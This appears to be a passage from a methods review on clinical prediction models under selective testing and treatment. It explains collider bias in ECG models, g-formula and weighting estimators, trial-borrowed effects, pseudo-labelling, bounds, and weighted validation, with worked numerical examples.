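P(Y_U = 1 | tested) / P(Y_U = 0 | tested) = π/(1 − π) × a/b

and among untested patients they are

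P(Y_U = 1 | untested) / P(Y_U = 0 | untested) = π/(1 − π) × (1 − a)/(1 − b)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients (5%) have the invisible form, and doctors use chest pain and blood results to decide whom to test. They test 90% of the patients who have it and 10% of those who don't, which is 45 of the 50 and 95 of the 950. The invisible form is therefore present in 45 of the 140 tested patients (32%) and 5 of the 860 untested ones (0.6%).

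These figures fit patients whose ECG looks normal, because doctors need some other reason to test them. When the ECG looks alarming, doctors test nearly everyone. If they test 95% of patients with the invisible form and 90% of those without it, 5.3% of tested patients have the invisible form, close to the 5% among all patients.

The next table adds a visible form of the disease, which affects 5% of patients with a normal-looking ECG and 25% of those with an alarming one. For simplicity, these shares are the same in tested and untested patients, and nobody has both forms.

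| | Normal-looking ECG | Alarming ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Either form, all patients | 10% | 30% |
| Either form, tested patients | 37% | 30% |
| Either form, untested patients | 6% | 28% |

A model trained on the tested patients would correctly learn that, among them, a normal-looking ECG goes with a higher risk of disease. Applied to untested patients, it would rank those with normal ECGs as higher risk than those with alarming ones, although the alarming ECGs carry almost five times the risk.

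In the whole population, an alarming ECG and a disease that doesn't show on the ECG are unrelated, but each makes a patient more likely to be tested. Among tested patients, the absence of one therefore makes the other more probable, an effect statisticians call collider bias.

### The simulation and the weighting test

Schubert and colleagues simulated this process with a single number between 0 and 1 in place of the ECG. Patients with a higher number were more likely to have the visible disease. The invisible disease was unrelated to the number but usually came with a clinical clue that was available to the doctors but not to the model. They calculated the exact risk of disease among tested patients at each value and ranked the untested patients by that risk.

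The researchers gradually moved from random testing to testing fully guided by the ECG and the clue. The invisible form made up 70% of all cases. At first the AUC among untested patients rose slightly, because doctors were finding invisible cases, which left fewer of them in that group. It then fell below 0.5 a little over halfway along and reached 0.38 under fully guided testing. A ranking based only on the risk of the visible disease remained better than chance. Because the researchers used exact risks rather than a fitted model, neither more data nor a better algorithm would have prevented the reversal.

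Under fully guided testing, the AUC fell below 0.5 only once invisible cases made up about 35% to 40% of all cases. Given the simulation's other settings, that means roughly 10% to 12% of all patients had the invisible disease. When the AUC reached 0.38, about 32% of all patients had it, far more than one would expect among people arriving at an emergency department.

Analysts often correct for selection by giving extra weight to tested patients who resemble the untested. If e is a patient's probability of being tested, the weight is (1 − e)/e, so a tested patient who had a 20% chance of a test gets a weight of 4. Schubert and colleagues tried this in ten runs, each with 30,000 simulated patients for training and another 30,000 for evaluation.

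| Training method | AUC, untested patients | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| Weights based on the ECG alone | 0.378 | 0.325 |
| Weights based on the ECG and the clue | 0.638 | 0.183 |
| Visible disease only, no weights | 0.638 | 0.214 |

Weights based on the ECG alone changed nothing, because they gave all tested patients with the same ECG the same weight and so left the disease rate among those patients as it was. Exchangeability, the term used earlier for treatment, failed because tested and untested patients with the same ECG had different risks. Adding the doctors' clue to the weights fixed the ranking, even though the final model still predicted from the ECG alone. With real records, an analyst would need to know what prompted each test, and much of that may never have been written down.

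Training on the visible disease alone produced an equally good ranking without such knowledge. Its probabilities were less accurate, as measured by the Brier score, because they left out the invisible cases among the untested. This approach also requires labels that distinguish visible from invisible disease.

### ECG models in hospital data

Schubert and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens in practice, using records from the emergency department of an American teaching hospital. They took three ECG models, each already trained on a large collection of ECGs, and trained them further on patients who had undergone catheterisation. The label was revascularisation within ten days, meaning that doctors had opened a blocked artery with a stent or bypassed it surgically.

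Among catheterised patients, the three models predicted revascularisation with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers then applied them to 42,671 patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test. Nobody knew which of these patients had blocked arteries, so the researchers used major adverse cardiovascular events in the next 30 days as a stand-in. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, so patients the models rated as higher risk had somewhat fewer events than those rated lower.

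They also trained models on a second dataset, from a hospital in Chongqing, China. All 18,909 patients in it had undergone imaging of their heart arteries, and the records distinguished types of acute coronary syndrome. They tested how well each model predicted the label it was trained on in held-out Chongqing patients, then how well it predicted 30-day events in the untested American patients.

| Label used for training | AUC for that label, Chongqing | AUC for 30-day events, untested American patients |
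|---|---|---|
| Heart attack with a fully or almost fully blocked artery | 0.866 | 0.709 |
| Heart attack with the classic ECG pattern (STEMI) | 0.908 | 0.693 |
| Heart attack without that pattern (NSTEMI) | 0.737 | 0.680 |
| Unstable angina | 0.618 | 0.310 |
| Any acute coronary syndrome | 0.648 | 0.517 |

Models trained on heart attacks that show up on the ECG did better because they could learn signs produced by the disease itself, and those signs mean much the same whether or not a doctor orders further tests. Among untested patients, split into ten equal groups by the blocked-artery model's score, the share with an event rose from 2.7% in the lowest group to 30.5% in the highest. With the unstable angina model's scores, the share fell from 34.3% to 5.7%.

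The model for any acute coronary syndrome gave high scores both to patients whose ECGs were typical of a heart attack and to patients whose ECGs resembled those of people doctors had tested for other reasons. Events were therefore common at both ends of its scale, and its AUC was close to chance. About 70% of its positive training labels were unstable angina, the same as the share of invisible cases in the main simulation.

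The NSTEMI result fits the theory less well. These heart attacks can also occur with a normal ECG, and Schubert and colleagues expected them to be harder to detect, yet the NSTEMI model transferred almost as well as the STEMI model. The ECG evidently contains more information about NSTEMI than the standard criteria use.

The unstable angina result may also have a simpler cause that does not require selective testing. In the Chongqing data, a patient with a heart attack generally counted as a negative example for unstable angina, so the model could have learned to give low scores to ECGs with signs of a heart attack. Consistent with this explanation, among patients who had undergone catheterisation, the model also tended to give lower scores to those who had 30-day events than to those who did not (AUC 0.402).

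### Later events as a stand-in for missed disease

Schubert and colleagues stress that a cardiac event within 30 days is not the same as a missed acute coronary syndrome. Some patients with missed disease have no event in that time, and other patients have events for unrelated reasons. When the researchers repeated the test with two narrower outcomes, the three American models had AUCs of 0.387 to 0.442 for deaths and 0.385 to 0.497 for events with raised troponin, a protein released by damaged heart muscle. The pattern holds for all three outcomes, but each can result from illnesses other than a blocked artery.

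The fall from about 0.75 to about 0.4 also reflects two changes, one in the patients and one in the outcome. Revascularisation is a treatment decision, and doctors may decide against it for a very frail patient with a badly abnormal ECG, even though that patient is at high risk of dying within a month. A model that learned this pattern would rank such patients too low even if selective testing had no effect.

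Schubert and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by testing the Chongqing models on the same outcome, 30-day events, in both groups of patients. The AUC of the model for any acute coronary syndrome was 0.573 among catheterised patients and 0.517 among the untested, a much smaller drop. The blocked-artery model did better among the untested (0.709 against 0.633). The comparison is still imperfect because catheterised patients often received treatment that could have prevented an event. The hospital data are consistent with the theory, but they do not show how much of the reversal came from selective testing.

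Schubert and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the same mechanism could affect models that read mammograms. One early form of breast cancer often appears as specks of calcium, while another type can be invisible on a mammogram and be found through a lump or a different scan. A model trained on all cancers confirmed by biopsy would learn from both and might associate some normal-looking mammograms with cancer.

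They recommend choosing labels that the input can reveal, or adding the missing information, such as symptoms and blood tests, to the input. A narrower label also narrows the question the model can answer. A low score from the blocked-artery model is some reassurance about one kind of heart attack, but a patient with unstable angina could receive the same low score. A doctor deciding whether to send home a patient with chest pain needs to know about both conditions.

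## Estimating the counterfactual target from real data

Analysts estimate a missing outcome from other patients whose outcome is on record. To judge how a treated patient would have fared without treatment, they look at similar patients who went untreated. Those patients are a fair guide only under the three assumptions introduced earlier, which Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, state for a treatment a and measured features X:

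- consistency: if A = a, then Y = Y(a)
- exchangeability: Y(a) is independent of A, given X
- positivity: P(A = a | X = x) > 0 for every x that occurs in the population

### How each assumption can fail

Consistency fails when one entry in the records covers several different treatments. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of insulin, which some patients inject and others receive from a pump. If the two work differently, "the outcome under insulin" is not a single quantity. An analyst can check whether outcomes differ between injections and pumps only if the records name the device.

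Exchangeability fails when doctors act on something that is missing from the records and also affects the outcome. For example, doctors might choose a treatment partly by how patients describe their quality of life. If the records omit those descriptions, two patients can look identical in the data although the untreated one was healthier. This can't be detected from the data, because nobody knows how the treated patient would have done without treatment.

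Knowledge from outside the data can still suggest that exchangeability fails. In a 2026 study of UK primary care records, Sperrin and colleagues tried to estimate the effects of heart drugs, and the estimates went in the opposite direction from what was expected. They took this as a sign that something unmeasured had influenced who got the drugs. Effects in the expected direction would have been reassuring but would not have proved exchangeability.

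Positivity fails when doctors treat every patient of a certain kind. If everyone with very high cholesterol gets a statin, the data include no untreated patients from whom to estimate their risk without one. Lin and colleagues list a very strong indication for treatment as a source of bias in estimates of untreated risk. This failure is easier to detect, because an analyst can count the untreated patients of each kind. With dozens of features, the gaps are harder to spot, but they tend to cause a handful of patients to dominate the calculation. That happened in the UK study, where reweighting reduced the effective sample size to a small fraction of the actual one.

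### The g-formula

Suppose a hospital has 100 patients with a mild form of a disease and 100 with a severe form. Within each group, doctors choose at random whom to treat.

| | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Treated | 20 | 80 |
| Untreated | 80 | 20 |
| Risk of death without treatment | 10% | 50% |
| Deaths among the untreated | 8 | 10 |

Of the 100 untreated patients, 18 died (18%). If none of the 200 patients had been treated, 60 would have died (30%). The raw rate underestimates this because 80 of the 100 untreated patients had the mild form.

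The g-formula corrects this by finding the untreated death rate within each group and then averaging the rates over all patients, treated and untreated:

P(Y(0) = 1) = Σₓ P(Y = 1 | A = 0, X = x) × P(X = x) = 10% × 0.5 + 50% × 0.5 = 30%

Real data have too many features for a table like this one. Instead, the analyst fits a model to only the untreated patients, uses it to predict every patient's risk without treatment, and averages the predictions.

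The averaging also solves a practical problem. A research dataset may contain a measure of severity that a family doctor won't have when using the finished tool. Boyer and colleagues separate the full set of features X, which the analyst needs for exchangeability, from the smaller set X* that the tool will use. The estimate for treatment a is then

E[ E(Y | X, A = a) | X* ]

In the example, a tool should give 10% or 50% if it uses severity, and 30% if it doesn't. An ordinary model that omits severity and is fitted to the untreated patients would give 18%.

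### Inverse probability weighting

Weighting gives the same answer without a model of the outcome. The analyst estimates each patient's chance of receiving the care they did receive and weights the patient by one divided by that chance. Mild patients had an 80% chance of going untreated, so each untreated one counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 patients. Severe patients had a 20% chance, so each untreated one counts as 1/0.2 = 5.

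The 80 untreated mild patients now stand for 100, and the 20 untreated severe patients also stand for 100. The 8 deaths among the mild patients count as 10, and the 10 deaths among the severe patients count as 50. That makes 60 deaths in 200 patients, or 30%.

The analyst fits the prediction model to the untreated patients using these weights. Boyer and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they could compare the predictions with every patient's true untreated outcome. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 3.6 to 1.0 when the model's form matched the true relationship. When they fitted a straight line to a curved relationship, the error fell only from 17.5 to 15.0, because weighting corrects for who received treatment but not for a badly chosen model.

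A doubly robust estimate combines the two methods and is correct if either the outcome model or the treatment model is correct. Suppose the analyst's outcome model ignores severity and predicts an 18% risk for everyone. It then predicts 14.4 deaths among the untreated mild patients, which is 6.4 too many, and 3.6 among the untreated severe patients, which is 6.4 too few. After weighting, the excess becomes 8 deaths and the shortfall becomes 32, so the model underpredicts by 24 deaths in 200 patients, or 12 percentage points. Adding 12 points to the predicted 18% gives 30%. If the outcome model had been correct and the weights wrong, the errors would have averaged zero within each group, so the weights would not have mattered.

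None of these methods helps when exchangeability fails. Suppose that, instead of choosing among the severe patients at random, doctors had treated the 80 sickest, whose risk of death without treatment was 70%. The true death rate without treatment for all 200 patients would then be 38%. But the 20 untreated severe patients would still have a 50% death rate, so the records of untreated patients would look the same and every method above would still give 30%.

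Poor positivity makes the estimate unstable. If doctors had treated 99 of the 100 severe patients, the one left untreated would have a weight of 100. The estimate for all 200 patients would be 55% if that patient died and 5% if they survived.

### Weighting when treatment starts later

A patient's condition changes over the years, and doctors respond to the changes. High cholesterol leads to a statin, the statin lowers cholesterol, and the new reading affects the next decision. An analyst who wants the untreated risk over ten years therefore has to account for a series of decisions. The usual method has four steps:

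1. Divide the follow-up into periods, such as the time between check-ups.
2. In each period, estimate every untreated patient's chance of staying untreated, given all measurements so far.
3. End a patient's follow-up when treatment starts.
4. Weight those who remain by one divided by the product of their chances so far.

A woman might have an 80% chance of staying off statins in the first period. A high cholesterol reading then lowers her chance to 50% in the second. If she is still untreated at the end, her weight is 1/(0.8 × 0.5) = 2.5, so she counts for herself and for 1.5 similar people who started the drug. Without the weights, ending follow-up at treatment would distort the estimate of untreated risk, as it did in the invented transplant example.

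Boyer and colleagues applied the method to an American study of heart disease that had examined its participants repeatedly since 2000. They selected 4,149 people who had not taken statins and met most of the criteria for considering one. Of these, 288 later had a heart attack or stroke or died of heart disease. The weighted model was designed to estimate the risk if nobody started a statin. An ordinary model that ignored later statin use generally underestimated that risk, according to a check that used the same kind of weights.

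The data were less complete than the method ideally requires. Participants reported statin use only at examinations, so the researchers picked a random month between two examinations as the starting date. They also dropped people who left the study or died of other causes first.

Analysts can instead keep the follow-up after treatment starts and fit a marginal structural model, which estimates the treatment's effect using weights to balance the treated and the untreated. The model can predict risk under several plans, such as starting treatment now or never starting it. Lin and colleagues also describe neural networks that extend the idea to several drugs and doses. These networks need long, detailed records and still depend on exchangeability at every decision.

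### Borrowing the effect of treatment from trials

When doctors' reasons for treating are missing from the records, it may be safer not to estimate the treatment's effect from those records. Xu and colleagues instead assumed, based on trials, that statins lower risk by 25%. They split each person's follow-up at the first prescription, fixed the drug's effect in the later part, and used software to estimate everything else. Roughly, if a group had 60 heart attacks and strokes in its untreated years and 15 in its treated years, the model counts the 15 as 20 (15/0.75) when it estimates risk without statins.

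In their commentary on the study, Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021) point out that this approach avoids the usual need for exchangeability and positivity. It instead requires that the effect measured in trials also holds for the people in the records, and it ignores the uncertainty in the trials' estimate. Xu and colleagues expected the average effect in practice to be smaller than 25%, partly because many people stop taking their pills. If they were right, their correction was somewhat too large.

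Some measures of effect also change when analysts average over different kinds of patients. Suppose a drug halves the odds of death for everyone in the invented hospital. The risk falls from 10% to 5.3% for mild patients and from 50% to 33.3% for severe ones. Averaged over both groups, it falls from 30% to 19.3%. Trial analysts who ignored severity would report an odds ratio of 0.56, although the ratio is 0.50 for every patient. A developer who put 0.56 into a model that includes severity would understate the benefit. Risk ratios don't have this problem, but odds ratios and hazard ratios do, and many prediction models work with odds or hazards.

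### Four million people in UK primary care

The 2026 study by Sperrin and colleagues is the largest recent attempt to use trial effects in this way. They drew random samples of two million women and two million men from UK primary care records, with follow-up from 2005 to early 2020. They built models to predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease on half the records and evaluated them on the other half.

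They compared five models:

- The ordinary model treats blood pressure medication as just another feature.
- The treatment offset model fixes the medication's effect at a value from trials.
- The unexposed mediator model does the same but always uses the patient's blood pressure from before the medication, to avoid counting its benefit twice.
- The modifiable risk factor model represents each treatment by what it does to blood pressure, cholesterol and body mass index, and fixes the effect of each of these on risk. One unit of systolic pressure, for example, changes the hazard by 2.5%.
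- The two-component model uses an ordinary prediction for the patient's first visit and applies the fixed effects only to changes from then on.

The researchers illustrated the models with Jane, an invented 65-year-old with type 2 diabetes and a systolic blood pressure of 140. The table's figures for the last two models are based on the assumption that medication lowers her pressure to 120. The calibration index is the average gap between predicted risks and the estimated frequency of disease, so an index of 0.005 means an average gap of half a percentage point.

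| Model | Jane's risk without medication | With medication | Calibration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3% | 17.7% | 0.001 |
| Treatment offset | 17.3% | 12.8% | 0.001 |
| Unexposed mediator | 17.5% | 13.0% | 0.001 |
| Modifiable risk factor | 18.7% | 12.0% | 0.005 |
| Two-component | 16.9% | 10.7% | 0.001 |

The ordinary model gets the effect of medication backwards, for the same reason as the New Zealand model described earlier, yet its calibration index is as good as any. The index improves from 0.005 for the modifiable risk factor model to 0.001 for the two-component model. Holding so many effects fixed had made the predictions fit less well, and the ordinary baseline restored the fit. Half a point matters more than it sounds because the median age in the samples was about 35 and most people's risk was low. For the 10% of people with the largest gaps, the modifiable risk factor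 model was off by at least 1.4 points and the two-component model by at least 0.2.

"No action" has two meanings in these results. The treatment offset and unexposed mediator models estimate a patient's risk if they take no blood pressure medication for ten years. The modifiable risk factor and two-component models estimate the risk if the patient continues their current medication, including statins. The two targets differ for a man who already takes blood pressure tablets, and a doctor who mistook one for the other could misjudge how much another drug would help him.

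The choice of target also affects a model's measured performance. The models that predicted risk without medication ranked patients slightly better (0.880, against 0.868 and 0.871 on a measure similar to the AUC). Sperrin and colleagues attribute this to medication lowering the risk of people who would otherwise be at high risk. Without it, patients' risks differ more, which makes patients easier to rank.

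The two-component model can estimate the effect of almost any combination of changes. If Jane brought her blood pressure, cholesterol and weight to healthy levels, her risk would fall from 16.9% to 6.2%. This assumes that a given fall in blood pressure lowers risk by the same amount whether it comes from a drug or from exercise, and that the separate effects combine the way the model combines them. The model relies on the values from the first visit for as long as it is in use, although the date of that visit is largely arbitrary. Cholesterol was missing for 83% of people, so the researchers filled in most of the values statistically. Not starting a statin has a clear meaning, but Sperrin and colleagues admit that they can't say exactly what the absence of a lifestyle change would be.

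### Comparing proton therapy with predictions for photon therapy

When a treatment is new, older records show how patients did without it. Meijerink and colleagues describe how radiotherapy researchers use such records. Proton therapy can deliver less radiation to healthy tissue than conventional photon therapy, but it is expensive. In the Dutch setting they describe, patients with head and neck cancer received proton therapy only if a model predicted that it would lower their risk of swallowing problems by more than ten percentage points.

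This rule leaves no similar patients on photon therapy to compare with, so positivity fails among current patients. The researchers look to the past instead. They fit a model to patients who had photon therapy before protons were available, use it to predict how each proton patient would have done with photons, and subtract:

effect = average of (observed outcome − predicted outcome under photons)

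Planners had drawn up both a proton and a photon plan for each patient, so the model could use the photon dose each proton patient would have received. Meijerink and colleagues illustrated the method with synthetic data based on the Dutch setting, covering 750 earlier patients and 93 proton patients. Swallowing problems occurred in 25% of the proton patients, and the model predicted a rate of 47% if they had received photons, for an estimated benefit of 22 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 31). Because the data are synthetic, the figure illustrates the calculation and is not evidence about proton therapy.

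The estimate is valid under five conditions. One, transportability, requires that similar patients have the same risk under photons now as in the earlier period. If dose planning has improved in ways the model doesn't include, the prediction of 47% is too high and makes protons look better than they are. Another, ignorability, is the exchangeability condition for current patients. Given the model's features, the choice of protons must be unrelated to how patients would have done with photons. The model leaves out how far the cancer has spread into the lymph nodes. Further spread may both make protons more attractive and raise the risk of swallowing problems, so the prediction could also be too low.

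Consistency would fail if photon machines of different ages delivered the same planned dose with different accuracy. Positivity now requires the older records to include patients like those who get protons. A hospital that never treated tumours in a certain part of the throat can't supply predictions for them. Finally, the model must have the right form, because fitting a straight line to a curved effect of age would bias the predictions even if the other four conditions held.

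Researchers can check the model's predictions indirectly. In the synthetic example, 207 patients still received photons in the later period, and the model's predictions for them were right on average. But those patients had not qualified for protons, so the model could still be wrong about the 93 who did. When the researchers entered the proton doses for the 93, the model overestimated their risk by 5 points, with wide uncertainty. If it overestimated their risk under photons by the same amount, the benefit of protons would be 17 points instead of 22.

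### Filling in missing diagnoses

If tested and untested patients with the same recorded features have the same disease rate, a model trained on the tested patients is right for both. In practice it may have few examples from groups that doctors seldom test. In *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, Chang and Wiens (2024) use every patient instead, through a method called expectation-maximisation, which alternates between guessing the missing labels and retraining the model. It works as follows:

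1. Train a disease model on the tested patients.
2. Train another model to estimate each patient's chance of being tested, t̂, from their features and their group, such as sex or ethnicity.
3. Give each untested patient the disease model's current estimate as a provisional label, Q. Tested patients keep their real result.
4. Retrain the disease model on all patients, with a penalty that uses t̂, and go back to step 3 until the estimates settle.

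For each patient, the retraining minimises

L(Q, ŷ) + Q × L(ỹ, ŷ × t̂)

where ŷ is the new estimate, ỹ is the recorded label (0 for anyone untested) and L is a standard measure of error. For untested patients, the penalty pushes the estimate down, and pushes harder the more likely a test was. With a provisional label of 40%, the formula on its own gives a new estimate of 40% if the patient had no chance of a test, 35% if the chance was 50%, and 30% if it was 90%. Results from tested patients with similar features pull the other way. Relative to the rest, patients in undertested groups therefore move up the ranking.

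The penalty is a deliberate counterweight and isn't implied by the missing result, because the absence of a test already explains why the label is 0. Chang and Wiens evaluated their method on a simulated population in which doctors tested a quarter of patients and tested one group twice as often as the other. Counting untested patients as healthy gave a typical AUC of 0.657, their method gave 0.787, and training only on tested patients gave 0.815. Their method had the smallest difference in performance between the groups. It was also more robust when they varied how the disease related to the features, with a worst AUC of 0.768, compared with 0.623 for training only on tested patients.

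They then used the records of 5,301 intensive care patients, about 90% of whom had been tested for sepsis, and hid some of the labels to imitate selective testing. Their method reached an AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the labels. Neither figure is high, so the result is better evidence that the method can recover lost labels than that it can predict sepsis.

The method assumes that tests are accurate and that doctors choose whom to test using only what is in the data. It provides no information about patients who have no chance of being tested. It also does not address the situation Schubert and colleagues describe, in which doctors choose whom to test based partly on clues that are not in the data.

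Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, allow for such clues. Their model includes an unrecorded factor, such as how ill a patient looks, that affects both the risk of disease and the chance of a test. This factor is hard to estimate from the records alone, so the researchers add two pieces of outside knowledge. One is the rate of the disease in the whole population. The other is that some features, such as height in the case of cancer, affect testing only through the patient's risk.

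They applied the model to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank, a large British research database. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram. About 3% of those tested were diagnosed with breast cancer, which is 1.5% of the whole group. The records alone put no limit on the rate among the other 49%. Published statistics suggested a rate of 2% for the whole group, which implies about 1% among the untested women.

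Without the known rate, the model estimated that the risk of breast cancer first rises and then falls with age, which contradicts decades of research. British screening starts at about 50, so younger women who have a mammogram are unusual and often at high risk. With the known rate, the estimated risk rose with age as it should. The constraint fixes how many untested women have cancer, but the model still relies on its assumptions about the unrecorded factor to estimate which ones do. The published rate also counts only diagnosed cancers, so it leaves out cancers that are never diagnosed.

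Comparing doctors can supply information about untested patients that a single doctor's records lack. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the random assignment of cases to decision-makers as an instrumental variable, something that changes the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose an emergency department randomly assigns patients to two doctors. One tests 80% of her patients and finds the disease in 9% of all her patients. The other tests 40% and finds it in 6% of all his patients. The two groups are alike on average, so testing another 40% of patients found the disease in an additional 3% of all patients. If the first doctor tests everyone the second would have tested, 7.5% of the additional patients tested had the disease (3/40).

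This works even if both doctors rely on clues that nobody writes down. It fails if patients aren't assigned to doctors at random, for example because a nurse sends the sickest patients to the more thorough doctor. It also fails if the doctor who orders more tests is better at reading them. It provides no direct evidence about the 20% of patients whom neither doctor would test.

### Which targets these methods can reach

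The methods differ in the kind of counterfactual target they can estimate, even when their assumptions hold.

| Method | Target it can reach |
|---|---|
| g-formula and weighting | The outcome under a treatment, or a rule for treating, that enough similar patients received |
| Weighting over time | The outcome under a lasting plan, such as never starting a statin |
| Effects from trials | Untreated risk, and risk under treatments that trials have tested |
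| Comparison with earlier patients | How patients on a new treatment would have done, on average, under the old one |
| Expectation-maximisation and known disease rates | The chance that an untested patient has the disease now |
| Doctors who test at different rates | The disease rate among patients whom only some doctors would test, or limits on the overall rate |

All the targets in the table concern care or tests that some patients have received. Outcomes under equal care in the broader sense, with the same promptness and skill for everyone, can be estimated only if the records measure those qualities and some patients of every kind received such care. Ideal care usually meets neither condition. The two-component model goes a little further by adding up effects from separate trials, so its 6.2% for Jane describes a combination that few people like her may ever have achieved. None of these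 methods can estimate outcomes in a society without health inequality.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

When an analyst has no good reason to assume exchangeability, the estimate should be a range. In the hospital with 200 patients, 18 of the 100 untreated patients died, and nobody knows how many of the 100 treated patients would have died without treatment. The untreated risk is therefore somewhere between 9% (18/200), if all of them would have survived, and 59% (118/200), if all would have died. The same reasoning gives a range of 34% to 95% for the Dutch dialysis records.

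Weaker assumptions than exchangeability can narrow the range. Suppose 21 of the treated patients died and the treatment never kills anyone. Those 21 would also have died without it, so the lower limit rises to 39/200, or 19.5%. If the analyst also assumes that doctors treated the sicker patients within each group, the untreated risk is at least the 30% that weighting gives. For transplants, where surgeons may prefer fitter patients, the same reasoning would make 30% the upper limit.

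Variation between doctors also narrows the range of possible disease rates. The emergency doctor who tested 80% of her patients found the disease in 9% of all her patients. The other 20% are unknown, so the true rate is between 9% and 29%. For her colleague's patients, the range is 6% to 66%. Because patients were assigned to the two doctors at random, the narrower range applies to both groups.

A sensitivity analysis starts from a single estimate and shows how far it moves when the assumption fails by a stated amount. Meijerink and colleagues recommend such analyses, along with bounds, for the proton comparison. Sperrin and colleagues made the trial effects in their evaluation 10% or 20% larger or smaller and found that calibration hardly changed across the whole cohort, partly because only about 3% of people were taking statins at the start and 7% to 8% were taking blood pressure medication.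 The changes were easier to see among people taking the drugs at the start, but still small.

These methods matter most when the decision to treat depends on a judgement about the outcome being predicted. Shen and colleagues used experts' guesses about cardiac arrest patients partly for this reason. Doctors withdraw life support because they expect a poor recovery, and that expectation rests partly on what they see at the bedside. Weighting by recorded features would then be hard to defend, because the records may not include what the doctors saw.

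In the hospital example, let d be the amount by which the untreated risk of the 80 treated severe patients exceeds that of the 20 untreated ones. The overall untreated risk is then 30% + 0.4 × d. If d is 20 percentage points, the overall risk is 38%, as in the case where doctors treated the sickest. If the hospital would change its policy only when this risk is 40% or more, d must be at least 25 points for the policy to change. We can't tell from the records whether d is that large, but the doctors who chose which patients to treat may have a fair idea.

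## Checking accuracy against outcomes nobody recorded

Developers can't check estimates of untreated risk in the usual way, by comparing predictions with recorded outcomes in held-out patients, because some of those patients received the treatment.

### How a correct prediction fails an ordinary test

In the invented hospital with 100 mild and 100 severe patients, doctors treated 20 of the mild patients and 80 of the severe ones. Suppose that treatment halves the risk of death and that a model correctly predicts the risk without treatment, which is 10% for mild patients and 50% for severe ones.

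| | Mild | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted deaths without treatment | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Recorded deaths, untreated patients | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Recorded deaths, treated patients | 1 | 20 | 21 |
| All recorded deaths | 9 | 30 | 39 |

The model predicts 60 deaths but the records show 39, so it seems to overstate the risk by more than half. A rival model that predicts the risk under current care (9% and 30%) matches the records exactly and has a better (lower) Brier score.

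| Model | Brier score against the records | Brier score if nobody received treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct untreated risk | 0.166 | 0.170 |
| Risk under current care | 0.146 | 0.190 |

A developer who relied on the records would choose the wrong model for deciding whom to treat. The records would also have led to the wrong choice in a simulation by Boyer and colleagues, where the target was the outcome without treatment. An ordinary test against recorded outcomes gave an error of 2.9 for a model that ignored treatment and 5.5 for one designed to predict the outcome without treatment. Their true errors in predicting that outcome were 3.6 for the first model and 1.0 for the second.

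One remedy is to test the model only on untreated patients. This works fairly well in the invented hospital, where the model predicts 18 deaths among them and 18 occur. The AUC is slightly low, at 0.72 instead of 0.74, because few severe patients remain. The remedy works much less well when treatment can start at any time during follow-up.

### Testing as if everyone had followed one plan

A better method comes from Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*. It reuses the weighting described in the previous section, this time to test a model instead of building one:

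1. Predict every patient's risk under the chosen strategy, such as never starting treatment.
2. End a patient's follow-up when the patient departs from the strategy, which may be on the first day.
3. Weight those who remain by one divided by their chance of having followed the strategy so far, given their measurements.
4. Compare the predictions with the weighted outcomes.

The analyst has to estimate the weights from the test data because the doctors in it may choose treatments differently from those in the data used to build the model.

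To check calibration, the analyst compares the average prediction for all patients with the weighted share who had the event, then repeats the comparison within ten groups ordered by predicted risk. In the invented hospital, applying the weights from the previous section (1.25 for mild patients and 5 for severe ones) to the 18 recorded deaths gives 60, which matches the prediction.

The AUC compares pairs of patients, so each pair's weight is the product of the two patients' weights. A pair with a severe patient who died and a mild patient who survived counts as 5 × 1.25 = 6.25 pairs. The weighted AUC is 0.74, the correct value.

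The weighted Brier score is

(1/n) × Σ wᵢ × (Yᵢ − rᵢ)²

where n is the number of all patients, wᵢ is a patient's weight, Yᵢ is the outcome and rᵢ is the predicted risk. The sum covers only patients who followed the strategy until the event or the end of the period. In the invented hospital, it gives the correct 0.170.

### What the simulations found

Keogh and van Geloven tested their method on simulated patients with five visits each. A measurement taken at every visit influenced both the outcome and the decision to treat, and 53% of patients started treatment at some point. They ran the simulation 1,000 times, with 3,000 test patients each time. To find the true performance, they generated the same patients' outcomes again with nobody treated.

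| Model and measure, for "never treated" | Truth | Only patients who followed the strategy | Weighted method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model: observed risk ÷ predicted risk | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Correct model: AUC | 0.571 | 0.629 | 0.572 |
| Model that predicts too high: observed ÷ predicted | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Model given inaccurate measurements: AUC | 0.554 | 0.596 | 0.554 |

Testing only on patients who never started treatment made the correct model look badly calibrated and the faulty one look nearly right. It also overstated the AUC. Patients who have the event early always stay in the test group because they can no longer start treatment, while patients who remain well may start it later and leave the group, so events are too common among those left. Keogh and van Geloven suggest that the group also has a wider spread of risks, which makes patients easier to rank.

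The same shortcut slightly understated the AUC for the strategy of starting treatment at once and continuing (0.578 instead of 0.580). Patients joined or left that test group on the first day, before any events, so early events could not affect who was in it. Those who started at once were somewhat sicker and more alike than the rest, which made them a little harder to rank by risk.

The researchers then broke the method's assumptions one at a time. In one test, positivity nearly failed because only 31 patients on average remained untreated after the last visit. The weighted AUC was then too high by 0.054, almost as large an error as that from testing only on patients who followed the strategy. With 73 untreated patients, the error was 0.021.

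Leaving the measurement that guided treatment out of the weights broke exchangeability. This made the AUC too high by 0.041 and the ratio of observed to predicted risk too low by 0.03. In a second set of simulations, where treatment and the measurement had stronger effects, the ratio was too low by 0.15, which would make a good model seem to overstate risk considerably. Even with broken assumptions, the weighted method had the smaller error in 58 of 64 comparisons in the first set and 52 of 64 in the second.

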